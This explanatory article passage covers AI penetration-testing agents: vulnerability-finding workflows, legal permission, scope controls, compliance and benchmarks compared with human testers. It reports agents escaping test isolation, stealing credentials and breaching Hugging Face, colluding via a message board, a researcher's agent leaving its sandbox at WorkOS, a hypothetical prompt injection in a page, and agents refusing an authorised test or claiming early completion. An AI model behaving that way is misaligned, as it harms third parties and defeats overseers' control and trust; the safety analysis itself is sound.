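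SRLabs, a security research firm, argues that security testing should be judged by its outcomes rather than by the number of vulnerabilities it finds. For open-source software, the important outcome is that the maintainers accept the report and release a fix. Hadrian has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws private, but it could publish totals without endangering anyone.

Neither a full write-up of the study nor a reply from the Dutch authorities seems to be public. Matthijs van Amelsfort, the director of the national cyber security centre, spoke to NOS for the same story as Fischer, but Tastan Sevinc quotes him only on AI and hacking in general.

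### Does the workflow matter more than the model?

Fischer concluded that security teams "don't need Mythos to find critical vulnerabilities". Mythos was one of the most capable models available, and Anthropic was then offering it only to selected organisations. One critical flaw found with a cheaper model is enough to support this modest claim.

Techzine, a trade publication, went further and cited OpenHack as a counterexample to the idea that bigger models perform better, though it conceded that better models may find more complex flaws. The cheap models found one serious flaw, but this is weak evidence for Techzine's view, since Hadrian does not report what else they found or what they missed.

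Niels Provos, a security engineer, provides better evidence on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. He built a workflow and ran it with several models. Runs with Anthropic's models cost $30 to $150 per codebase. The workflow rediscovered Mythos's best-known find, a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that Provos himself had introduced in 1998. However, he knew which code to point it at and had to steer a model by hand to prove the flaw. More impressively, with GLM 5.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, the workflow found a previously unknown flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years.

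But a smaller model could not run the workflow, and Provos used a stronger one to work out how serious GLM's discovery was. He concluded that a model still has to meet a minimum level of quality, but that ordinary commercial and open models now can.

The Dutch government takes a similar view. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd*, Van Weel and Aerts (2026) told parliament that finding vulnerabilities often does not require a frontier model, and that much of an AI product's ability comes from its harness. They cited independent research without identifying it, and did not mention Hadrian.

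Stronger models have a much larger public record of finding flaws. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models had found in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 flaws, including some that nobody had independently checked, and maintainers had patched 629. Those reports went to 680 projects, compared with Hadrian's dozen applications, so the larger total does not prove that stronger models were the reason.

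A British project is a closer match to the Dutch study. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, government teams used frontier models to check the public code of nine departments and patched hundreds of flaws. But the teams also built their own tools and kept what worked best, so this project also doesn't show how much of the result came from the models and how much from the workflow.

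A fair comparison would test a cheap model and a frontier model on the same code, each with and without the workflow. Suppose the code contains 40 flaws and the results look like this:

| Model | One open-ended prompt | Full workflow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap model | 5 flaws found | 18 flaws found |
| Frontier model | 16 flaws found | 30 flaws found |

In this invented example, the workflow helps find 13 or 14 more flaws, and the better model helps find 11 or 12 more. The workflow matters slightly more, but a team that used it with a cheaper model would miss 12 flaws that the frontier model could have found. So even if Hadrian is right about the workflow, its customers could still have good reason to want the best model.

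All four tests would need the same amount of human help, and reviewers who did not know which set-up had produced each finding. They would also need the same budget, which is hard to define because models that use more tokens do not always cost more. In Provos's runs, GLM 5.1 used about 27 million tokens per codebase and Anthropic's models about 10 million, but GLM cost roughly the same as the cheaper of Anthropic's models. Limiting tokens rather than spending would therefore put GLM at a disadvantage.

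The code should also be new to the models. Korda and Evron cite research in which models' pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on programming problems that had leaked into their training data.

Commercial interests pull in both directions here. Hadrian sells a workflow and uses other companies' models, while Anthropic sells models.

### The case for and against releasing it

Hadrian argues that attackers already have workflows like OpenHack, so keeping it private would mainly hold back defenders. The company calls the contents "methodology, not weaponry" because the experts look for types of flaws that any decent security textbook covers, and a person has to approve the work.

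The approvals help a careful user control a review, but they would not stop a criminal, who can approve every phase or remove the requirement. The textbook argument is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with Hadrian's main reason for promoting OpenHack, because a workflow that makes cheap models much better at finding flaws would do so for anyone who runs it.

Defenders have an advantage when the code is private. The wholesaler's developers can run OpenHack on their shop, while an outsider would first have to steal the code. With open-source software, such as the Dutch government's applications, both sides can start on the same day. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, and how much defenders benefit depends on how quickly they fix flaws. According to Anthropic, maintainers had patched about one in eight reported flaws, although some reports were only days old.

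NHS England, which runs the health service in England, responded to vulnerability reports by closing public access to its code repositories. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* criticises that decision and supports British government guidance from 14 May 2026, which rejects secrecy as a substitute for good security. Closing the code would have prevented an uninvited review like Hadrian's.

OpenHack's triage could improve the quality of the AI-assisted vulnerability reports sent to volunteers who maintain open-source software, but the tool also makes it easier to produce such reports in bulk. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the project had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent.

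Attackers without OpenHack could use other free tools, so its release is less dangerous than its critics might fear. OpenAnt, Provos's software and a framework from the code-hosting company GitHub are all public. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* says the company has used its framework to report more than 80 flaws, and argues that the security community moves faster when it shares knowledge. Defenders could use these tools too, so the release of OpenHack is also less important than Hadrian suggests.

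## Keeping testing agents within their permission

When Nova opens one customer's order from another customer's account, it sends the same request a criminal would. This is a penetration test rather than a crime because the wholesaler agreed to it. The wholesaler's permission covers only the agreed scope, so an agent that goes outside it is breaking into somebody's system, whatever its operator intended. This happened several times in 2026, and the organisations involved have described two of the cases in detail.

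### What the law counts as permission

Article 138ab of the Dutch Criminal Code makes it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and unlawfully. Logging in with someone else's password can qualify. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly forbids people from accessing programs or data when they know they are not authorised to. Under the Act, authorisation has to come from someone entitled to control the access, and it covers only the kind of access that person agreed to. Permission to read the wholesaler's orders therefore doesn't allow a tester to delete them.

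Both laws depend on a person's state of mind, so they are hard to apply when an agent strays outside its permission. A British tester who did not know that an agent had entered someone else's server would probably lack the knowledge that the offence requires. In Dutch law, intent also includes knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result. Someone who has read about this year's incidents and still runs an agent without effective limits may find it harder to claim that they didn't expect it to stray. In either country, the server's owner could still sue for damages.

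### Permission for other people's systems

The wholesaler can't give permission for everything its shop depends on, because a hosting company may own the server and a payment company may handle the cards. NCC Group's *Short Form Terms and Conditions* (2024), the contract of a large British testing firm, makes the client responsible for getting such third parties' consent. NCC Group can also require the client to approve the targets, dates and times on a form. Secarma's *Standard Security Testing Terms and Conditions* (2025), from another British tester, requires a signed authorisation form when the client orders a test.

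Hadrian treats third parties in much the same way. In its contract for Nova, the customer guarantees that it owns each target or has every consent the test requires, including from hosting providers. If the guarantee is false, Hadrian can hold the customer responsible, but the hosting company still hasn't consented. Amazon and Microsoft publish general rules that let customers test many of their own cloud systems without asking first. A small web host may have no such rules, in which case the wholesaler would have to ask for permission.

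A permission form that covers one week in March expires when the week ends, but Nova customers can start a test at any time. Negotiating targets, login details and forbidden actions before every test would defeat the purpose of testing on demand. Hadrian therefore argues for a standing authorisation, which stays in force under defined conditions, with reviews as applications, ownership and scope change.

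Those reviews matter because a standing authorisation can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose the wholesaler stops renting a cloud server but forgets to remove its address from the list, and the cloud company then rents the same address to a dental practice. Every later test of that address is an attack on the practice. With the one-week form, the mistake could cause harm for at most a week.

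Atlas raises a harder problem because nobody can list forgotten systems in advance. The permission has to cover something like "everything that belongs to us", and Hadrian's software then identifies which systems those are. If it attributes 20,000 systems to a bank and is right about 99.5% of them, the other 100 belong to someone else. Asking the customer to confirm each new system before testing it would reduce the risk but slow the process somewhat.

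### OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had switched off safeguards that its public products have, to find out the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without direct internet access, but they could reach one shared service that supplied software packages.

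OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training runs in May, agents had already turned the package service into a message board and used it to get onto the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people in charge when the service broke down in early July did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new route out.

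Agents that were stuck then looked for solutions elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, seemed a likely place to find the answers. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the rest.

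Over the next few days the agents combined stolen credentials with zero-days, flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker has a fix. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its logs.

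None of this improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the hidden answer by cheating, but had read online that the benchmark also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, though OpenAI's version did not.

OpenAI also published some of the agents' reasoning, which is the best evidence against letting an agent judge its own scope. One agent recognised that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents in the same situation refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, so an operator could not have known in advance how a given agent would behave.

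Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says it closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

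An OpenAI alarm went off on 19 July, and the company linked it to the Hugging Face breach the next day. OpenAI has since restricted access to the research model mainly responsible. It is building more isolated test environments and now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

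### A researcher's agent at WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and user-management software to other developers. On 30 October 2026 it noticed unusually many queries to its customer records and traced them to an internal tool for its sales staff. WorkOS's first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reported signs of an AI-assisted hacking framework and linked to recent reports of real intrusions with such tools.

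Then a security researcher got in touch and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been using ARTEX, a testing framework that criminals have also adopted, to run a benchmark of hacking skills, and had meant the agent to stay in an isolated environment.

According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent first got into the tool on 25 October. The tool was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential that WorkOS meant only for its developers' own machines. Five days later the agent copied records in bulk, including customers' contact details, account histories and summaries of sales calls and support conversations. An employee noticed after the copying had finished. The agent did not reach WorkOS's production services, and the researcher deleted the data.

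WorkOS blamed four gaps in its own protection: the exposed tool, the weak credential, the lack of a limit on requests, and slow detection. It has since blocked internet access to all the tools it develops for internal use and replaced credentials. It has also started testing its own systems with ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). WorkOS reports that the agent escaped from the researcher's environment but doesn't explain how, which would have been more useful to other testers.

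Neither case looked like a test to the company affected. WorkOS learned the truth because the researcher volunteered it, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

Both of these tests were supposed to run in isolation. Hadrian's tests can't, because Atlas and Nova have to reach live systems over the internet. Only a rule about which systems they may attack confines the agents. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* warns that an agent sent to test a company's own systems may also attack its suppliers without anyone's permission.

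The security company Sophos also compares three incidents with Anthropic's models. The oldest model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after identifying the systems as real. Mythos 5 recognised that it was on the open internet, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped. The order is encouraging, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

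### Limits outside the model

In September, Hadrian published an account of Nova's design, which concluded from the OpenAI case that a model cannot be the only safety mechanism. Hadrian wants the limits built into the software underneath the agent, where the agent's reasoning can't change them. OpenAI has some evidence that an agent's harness and instructions affect its behavior. In an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. That figure does not carry over to Nova, which has a different harness.

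Hadrian mostly describes controls that "can be" built, then states that its product applies them. It gives few details of how each one works in Nova.

The most important control is checking every request against the approved scope before sending it. A model that follows its scope instructions 9,999 times out of 10,000 would still send about five requests outside the approved scope in a test of 50,000. A simple program that compares each address with the approved list would catch them all, provided the list is correct.

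The contract promises less than this. Hadrian treats instructions about what is out of scope as "guidance only" and does not guarantee that Nova will follow them strictly. Nova may also visit addresses outside the scope, as long as it doesn't test them. That makes the check harder, because the software has to determine what a request does, and a visit and a test can differ by only a few characters.

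Hadrian's software may enforce the target address while the model is only told what the customer wants it to avoid within the application, but Hadrian does not say. Either way, an IT manager who wants Nova to avoid the button that cancels all open orders would be wise to have it test a copy of the shop.

A scope check also can't detect what the customer's server does with a request after receiving it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service they had permission to use. If the wholesaler's shop automatically passes orders to a supplier, an agent could cause problems at the supplier without contacting it directly.

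Hadrian also suggests leaving dangerous functions out of the agents' tools, so that an agent has no tool for wiping a database, for example. Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) recommends a list of forbidden destructive commands that an agent can't bypass. Leaving the function out is safer where possible, because a list has to cover every way of writing a command. Neither measure helps much when an ordinary request, such as cancelling an order, causes the harm.

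Rate limits, timeouts and a cap on how many operations run at once protect the customer's site from overload. OpenAI's agents overloaded the package service on 4 July and knocked it out. A test can still be thorough under a rate limit, since Nova could send 1.7 million requests in a day at 20 a second.

Hadrian suggests using disposable accounts and reversible tests for actions that change something. If an agent tests order cancellation on an account it created itself, no real customer loses an order. Some side effects are harder to reverse. A test order might reserve the last pair of wheels in stock or trigger an email to the warehouse. If a flaw lets the agent read real customers' invoices, that exposure can't be undone, and the wholesaler may have to treat the test itself as a disclosure of personal data.

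Human review before publication protects customers from false findings, but it happens after the agent has acted. In addition to safety checks before a risky test, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, calls for an emergency stop button and human approval of any ambiguous or high-risk action during the test. In its September account, Hadrian does not mention either measure, or any live monitoring of the agents' reasoning like OpenAI's.

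### A hostile page and a wrong boundary

An agent reads the pages it tests, and those pages can contain text meant to mislead it. Suppose an attacker writes in a product review in the wholesaler's trial shop that the test now includes the supplier's website. A person would dismiss this, but an agent might believe it, as one of OpenAI's agents believed the "GO" from another agent. Even if the review changed what the agent tried to do, a working scope check would stop it from attacking addresses outside its permission.

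The check would not help if text in the review led the agent to skip the checkout or record it as safe. Nova runs many specialists on every group of pages, which gives some protection because the text would have to mislead every specialist that could find the flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance wants suppliers to prove their agents can resist such text. Hadrian does not discuss the problem in its account of Nova's limits.

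Software can also work correctly and still enforce the wrong boundary. The dentist's address was on the approved list, so a scope check would let every request through. Something similar happened at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. Its exercises were meant to be offline, but OpenAI reported that a mistake in setting up the environment gave the models access to the public internet. Someone has to check who owns each target, and check again when the list changes, because better agents don't solve this problem.

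Hadrian cites no outside audit of the limits on its agents. According to its launch announcement for Nova, the company has a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate, but those cover its general security management. To test those limits, an auditor could place tempting targets just outside the permitted scope and count how often the agents attacked them. If the agents attacked none in 3,000 independent trials, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of such attacks was below about one in a thousand trials. Hadrian could publish that figure without revealing anything about its customers.

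The Cloud Security Alliance advises buyers to make sure that the contract and the supplier's insurance explicitly cover what the AI does on its own, so it is clear who pays if an agent exceeds its permission.

### What auditors and regulators accept

Many companies buy penetration tests partly because an auditor, a regulator or a large customer asks for one. Hadrian calls Nova's report "compliance-ready" and says the results "map to" the frameworks these parties use. Mapping labels each finding with the framework rules it relates to. If Nova finds that Anna can read Bram's order, for example, the report can list this under access control, which saves the auditor some searching. The wholesaler's compliance also depends on things Nova doesn't examine, such as who approves new staff accounts and how quickly the company installs updates.

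The frameworks' requirements differ considerably. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, and the other names appear in Nova's reports.

| Framework | What it asks for | What a Nova test can contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCI DSS | A penetration test at least once a year and after significant changes, from inside and outside the network, by a qualified and independent tester | Part of the external test, if the assessor accepts the tester |
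| SOC 2 | Controls that meet general criteria, with no compulsory penetration test | Evidence that the company tests its defences |
| ISO 27001 | A system for managing security risks, including technical flaws, with no compulsory yearly penetration test | Evidence that the company finds and corrects flaws |
| NIS2 | Risk management in important sectors, including ways to assess whether the measures work | Evidence for one part of that assessment |
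| DORA, regular testing | Yearly tests of the systems behind a financial firm's critical or important functions | One of several kinds of test |
| DORA, threat-led testing | A simulated attack on live systems at least every three years, for firms that the authorities select | Preparation |

PCI DSS is the most specific of these about ordinary penetration tests. If a wholesaler stores card data itself, it also needs a test from inside its network, but Nova works only from outside. The tester must also be qualified and organisationally independent, which is easier to apply to a person than to a group of AI agents whose results a person reviews. The card industry's 2017 guidance describes a penetration test as a manual process that may use automated tools. An assessor could read that as excluding Nova, or could treat Hadrian's reviewers as the testers and the agents as their tools.

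Threat-led testing under DORA is a different kind of exercise. Specialists first study which attackers are likely to target the bank and how they operate. Experienced testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, without most of its staff knowing. The test covers people and procedures as well as software. A bank could use Nova beforehand to get rid of the easier flaws, so that the expensive team spends its time on the difficult ones.

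Sellers of AI tests disagree about how fully their products can satisfy compliance standards. Aikido, one of the sellers, argues that SOC 2, ISO 27001 and PCI DSS do not specify who or what must carry out a test, and that an AI test meets the requirements for most companies. This is fair for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which leave a lot to the company and its auditor, but too generous for PCI DSS, which has rules about the tester.

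Hadrian is more cautious. It writes in *The ROI of agentic pentesting* (2026) that human-led testing remains important for compliance attestation, the formal confirmation that a company meets a standard. It recommends human testers where independence and formal assurance matter most, and Nova before releases, after repairs and between scheduled assessments. Under that advice, the wholesaler would keep hiring its two testers every March, at least until its auditor agreed in writing to accept something else.

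## How AI testing agents compare with human testers

Before the wholesaler replaces its two March testers with Nova, it needs to know whether Nova would find as much as they do. In the English announcement of its October round, Hadrian claims that Nova tests "on a human-pentest level and beyond". Hadrian repeats this in the German version, but in the Italian one it claims only that Nova's tests are comparable to human ones. According to a note under the Italian text, the original-language version is the official one, so Hadrian's official claim is the stronger one.

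No benchmark of Nova appears to be public. Hadrian's *Nova sample pentest report* shows buyers what they will receive but doesn't help them estimate how many flaws Nova misses. Hadrian promises the "same quality every time" on Nova's product page but gives no measurement. In September, Hadrian proposed four criteria for a testing agent: the model's reasoning ability, how much of the target the agent covers, how well it follows up leads, and how well its operator controls it. The criteria are sensible, but Hadrian gave no results for Nova on any of them.

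People at Hadrian review Nova's findings, so a fair comparison with a human team would include those reviewers on Nova's side and count their hours.

Without such a comparison, the best evidence comes from other agents of the same kind.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the first comprehensive comparison on a live network. Ten professionals and several AI agents attacked the computer science networks of a large research university, with its permission. The test covered about 8,000 machines in 12 sections of the network, five of which were reachable only through the university's private connection. The professionals and the agents all started with an ordinary student's account.

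The professionals each received $2,000 and had four days of access. The researchers asked them to work for at least ten hours during that time. Each of the ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system.

The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervisor model divides up the work and starts sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. A separate module tries to reproduce every suspected flaw before ARTEMIS submits it. To run for many hours, ARTEMIS regularly summarises its progress, clears the model's working memory and resumes from the summary.

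One ARTEMIS set-up used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Existing agents did much worse. Claude Code and a research agent called MAPTA refused the task, and another, Incalmo, got stuck while mapping the network. OpenAI's Codex reported after less than 20 minutes that it was finished. ARTEMIS used the same models and never refused, so the refusals came from the harness and its instructions.

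Lin and colleagues scored each flaw by adding points for how hard it was to detect, how hard it was to exploit, and how serious it was. Severity ranged from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. If a tester confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation points instead of adding them all. For example, a critical flaw with 4 points for detection and 5 for exploitation would earn 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 points if the tester exploited it, and 4 − 1 + 8 = 11 if the tester only confirmed it.

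| Place | Tester | Real findings | False findings | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 0 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third-best professional | 13 | 0 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 0 | 25.4 |
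| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 3 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. Its mixed-model set-up also ranks second on severity alone, and third on either difficulty or the number of real findings. The winner had a head start from studying the university's public systems before the test officially began. But each ARTEMIS set-up ran only once, and the team that built ARTEMIS also devised the scoring. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

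The professionals' scores ranged from 25 to 111, which makes "human-pentest level" a very loose standard. Codex beat two of the professionals in under 20 minutes. If Hadrian means that Nova is better than some professional testers, the claim is easy to believe, but a customer learns very little from it.

The study's summary lists a cost of $18 an hour for an AI set-up, against $60 for a professional. But that set-up came seventh, and the one that came second cost $59 an hour.

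Cost per real finding is a better comparison. Over the ten hours that counted, it was about $30 for the GPT-5 set-up and $66 for the mixed one. Ten professionals made 69 real findings in total, counting a flaw more than once if several of them found it. At $60 an hour, they would have cost $6,000, or $87 per finding. These figures leave out the cost of the researcher who watched every agent session and could stop it, so the better agent may not have been cheaper.

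### What ARTEMIS got wrong and what it missed

Two of the professionals' 71 findings were false, compared with seven of ARTEMIS's 22. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had returned a success code but had only sent the login page again, which someone looking at a browser would have noticed immediately.

Hadrian's reviewers should catch errors like that. They would have made ARTEMIS's report more accurate but wouldn't have raised its score, because the formula gives points for vulnerabilities found and doesn't deduct any for false findings.

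Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS also found the tool but had trouble operating the interface. It searched the web for known problems with the product, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on.

Lin and colleagues tested whether ARTEMIS could have exploited the flaws it missed. They chose four of these flaws and gave hints of varying detail to ARTEMIS running on GPT-5, with up to two hours per attempt. It found each flaw at least once, but one only with the most detailed hint. The researchers concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than carrying out the attack.

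It often stopped looking for the target flaw after finding something less serious on the same machine. Nova's first sweep, which runs every specialist on every part of an application, could reduce this problem. Hadrian describes this exhaustive sweep in its September account, but its earlier *A Frontier AI model is not a pentest* (2026), published in May, describes an orchestrator that concentrates effort where the impact is likely to be highest. Hadrian may have changed the design in between, or it may have described two stages of the same test.

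ARTEMIS also found a flaw in an older server that all ten professionals missed. Six of them had used the same flaw to break into another server through its modern management page. The older server's encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to open its page, and they gave up. ARTEMIS doesn't need a browser, and both of its set-ups got in.

Human testers also miss many flaws. Together the ten professionals found 49 different flaws, most of which turned up in only one or two people's results. Even the two who found 13 each found only about a quarter of the total, and nobody knows how many flaws all ten missed.

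Real penetration tests usually last one to two weeks, which gives people more time to follow up on what they find. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS attacked a whole network, while Nova tests one web application at a time, so ARTEMIS's ranking doesn't directly apply to Nova.

### Why prepared exercises predict so little

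ARTEMIS used models from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger attackers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 found and exploited previously unknown flaws. Hadrian considers that incident the clearest public evidence of what models can do, but adds that an agent's success on one attack path is little evidence of how thoroughly it examined everything else. Customers who buy a penetration test are paying for that thoroughness as well as for successful attacks.

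Most benchmarks of hacking agents measure only the first. They use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the organisers plant a flaw in a small system and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it. An agent that retrieves the flag passes. These exercises are easy to score and repeat, but the agent starts with the information that a flaw exists and can stop once it has the flag.

Scores on security exercises can be misleading, as the results for ARTEMIS show. On Cybench, a set of these exercises, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. The exercises barely required ARTEMIS's main strength, organising hours of work across many machines.

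Companies can also tune an agent to a benchmark. Cobalt, which sells both human and AI penetration tests, reports in *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* that it got its agents to solve 103 of the 104 exercises in XBEN, a public set, by rewriting their instructions and changing their specialisations. As the scores rose, the agents got worse at testing real applications, so Cobalt shelved that version.

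Cobalt adds that XBEN doesn't test the boundaries between users with different roles. Flaws in access control, which includes those boundaries, are the second most common kind in Cobalt's own web application tests. Such a flaw would let Anna read Bram's order, and an agent with a perfect XBEN score might still miss it in the wholesaler's shop.

Ethiack, a Portuguese company that sells a testing agent, had a similar experience. Conde (2026), in *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World*, reports that improvements on controlled benchmarks often did not carry over to the agent's work for real clients.

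### Counting the flaws an agent missed

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, tried to measure coverage directly. They took three practice applications deliberately built with flaws and had security researchers list every flaw they knew of, 108 in total. Each agent received only a web address and an instruction to find and exploit everything it could.

Matching reports to flaws is hard because an agent can describe the same problem in many ways. A language model compares each report with every flaw on the list and notes all plausible matches. From these, an algorithm makes as many pairs as possible, using each report and each flaw at most once.

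Suppose the list for the wholesaler's shop has two entries: customers can open each other's orders, and they can open each other's invoices. An agent submits a vague report that customers can see each other's documents, which fits both entries, and a precise report about orders, which fits only the first. If the software paired the vague report with the orders entry, the precise report would have no match and would look like a duplicate. Pairing the vague report with the invoices entry instead credits the agent with two flaws. This is perhaps generous to the vague report, but each entry can be paired with only one report, so an agent can't gain extra credit by reporting one flaw ten times.

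Reports that match no flaw on the list count as false positives, and any listed flaw left unmatched counts as missed. Because the list may be incomplete, experts periodically review the unmatched reports and add any real flaws to it. The researchers checked the method against 50 reports that experts had already judged, and on average it got about one wrong.

They ran nine combinations of agent and model three times each. Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* adds results for the company's own agent, Hackian. The approximate figures below are calculated from the precision that Conde and colleagues give for Claude Code and the published differences between the set-ups.

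| Agent and model | Known flaws found in one run | Share of reports that were real, ignoring duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackian | 62 of 108 (57%) | 91% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 of 108 (45%) | 81% |
| PentAGI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 of 108 (44%) | 70% |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 32 of 108 (30%) | 82% |
| Strix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% (28 of 108) | 95% |

A customer who judged these agents by false positives alone would choose Strix, which missed almost three quarters of the flaws. Hadrian advertises zero false positives for Nova, but even if that is true, it doesn't show whether the share of flaws Nova finds is closer to Hackian's or Strix's.

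The choice of model also affected the results, as PentAGI found about 15 more flaws with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with GPT-5.4. A change in the OpenAI models that Hadrian uses could make a similar difference to a Nova test. PentAGI's result is weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would perform in Hadrian's harness, though, because ARTEMIS and CyAgent got very different results with the same model, GPT-5.

These figures may be too high for real applications. The practice applications and descriptions of their flaws are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The list also omits any flaw that neither the experts nor the agents noticed. But models have improved since the experiments, so today's agents would probably find more.

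Conde and colleagues did not include human testers in their experiments, so nobody knows how many of the 108 flaws two people would have found in a week. Ethiack, which makes Hackian, also designed the test in which Hackian led. The company acknowledges in *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* that readers should distrust results like this, and it has published the method and the list of flaws so that others can check them. Hadrian could run Nova on the same three applications for little more than the cost of the computing.

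One of the three applications comes from XBEN. An agent passes the original exercise by retrieving a single flag, but Ethiack counted 18 real flaws in the application that the exercise doesn't measure.

### What a second and third run add

Language models don't give the same answer every time, and small differences early in a test can send an agent down another path. If one run has a 0.6 probability of finding a given flaw, three independent runs will all miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the probability that at least one finds it is about 0.94. This would be a strong argument for cheap software, because few companies could afford to hire three human teams in a row.

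Real runs aren't fully independent because they share a model with the same knowledge gaps and a harness with the same tools. If an agent can't operate a graphical interface in one run, it won't be able to in the next.

Flaws also differ in difficulty. Suppose an application has ten flaws, and an agent has a 0.9 chance of finding each of five and a 0.3 chance of finding each of the others. The average is still 0.6. Three runs will almost certainly find all the easy ones, but have only a 0.66 chance of finding each hard one, so the average rises to 0.83 instead of the 0.94 it would reach if all ten were equally hard to find. If the agent always finds the same six flaws and never finds the other four, extra runs add nothing.

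On one application, Ethiack found that 75% of the real flaws PentAGI reported with Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned up in all three runs. If the runs were independent and each had a 0.6 probability of finding a given flaw, that figure would be 23%. Strix's runs overlapped much less even though it used the same model, so the harness can affect how much an agent's findings vary between runs.

When Conde and colleagues combined Strix's three runs, the share of flaws it found across all three applications nearly doubled, from 26% to a little over half. It would have reached about 60% if the runs had been independent and every flaw equally hard to find.

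Combining runs also combines their false positives. PentAGI with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced so many that its overall score, which balances real flaws found against false reports, got worse on two of the three applications. Nova's reviewers could remove the false reports, but they would have to read three times as many.

The wholesaler should be careful with the promise of the "same quality every time". Nova's exhaustive first sweep removes one source of variation, but each specialist could still miss a flaw in one run and find it in the next. If a second Nova test finds a new flaw in unchanged code, the first test missed it.

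Nova also keeps what it learned in earlier tests. That could save time and direct the agents to places they neglected before, or it could lead them back to places they had already tested. Conde and colleagues started every run from scratch, so their results don't show which is more likely.

### Seventeen million actions

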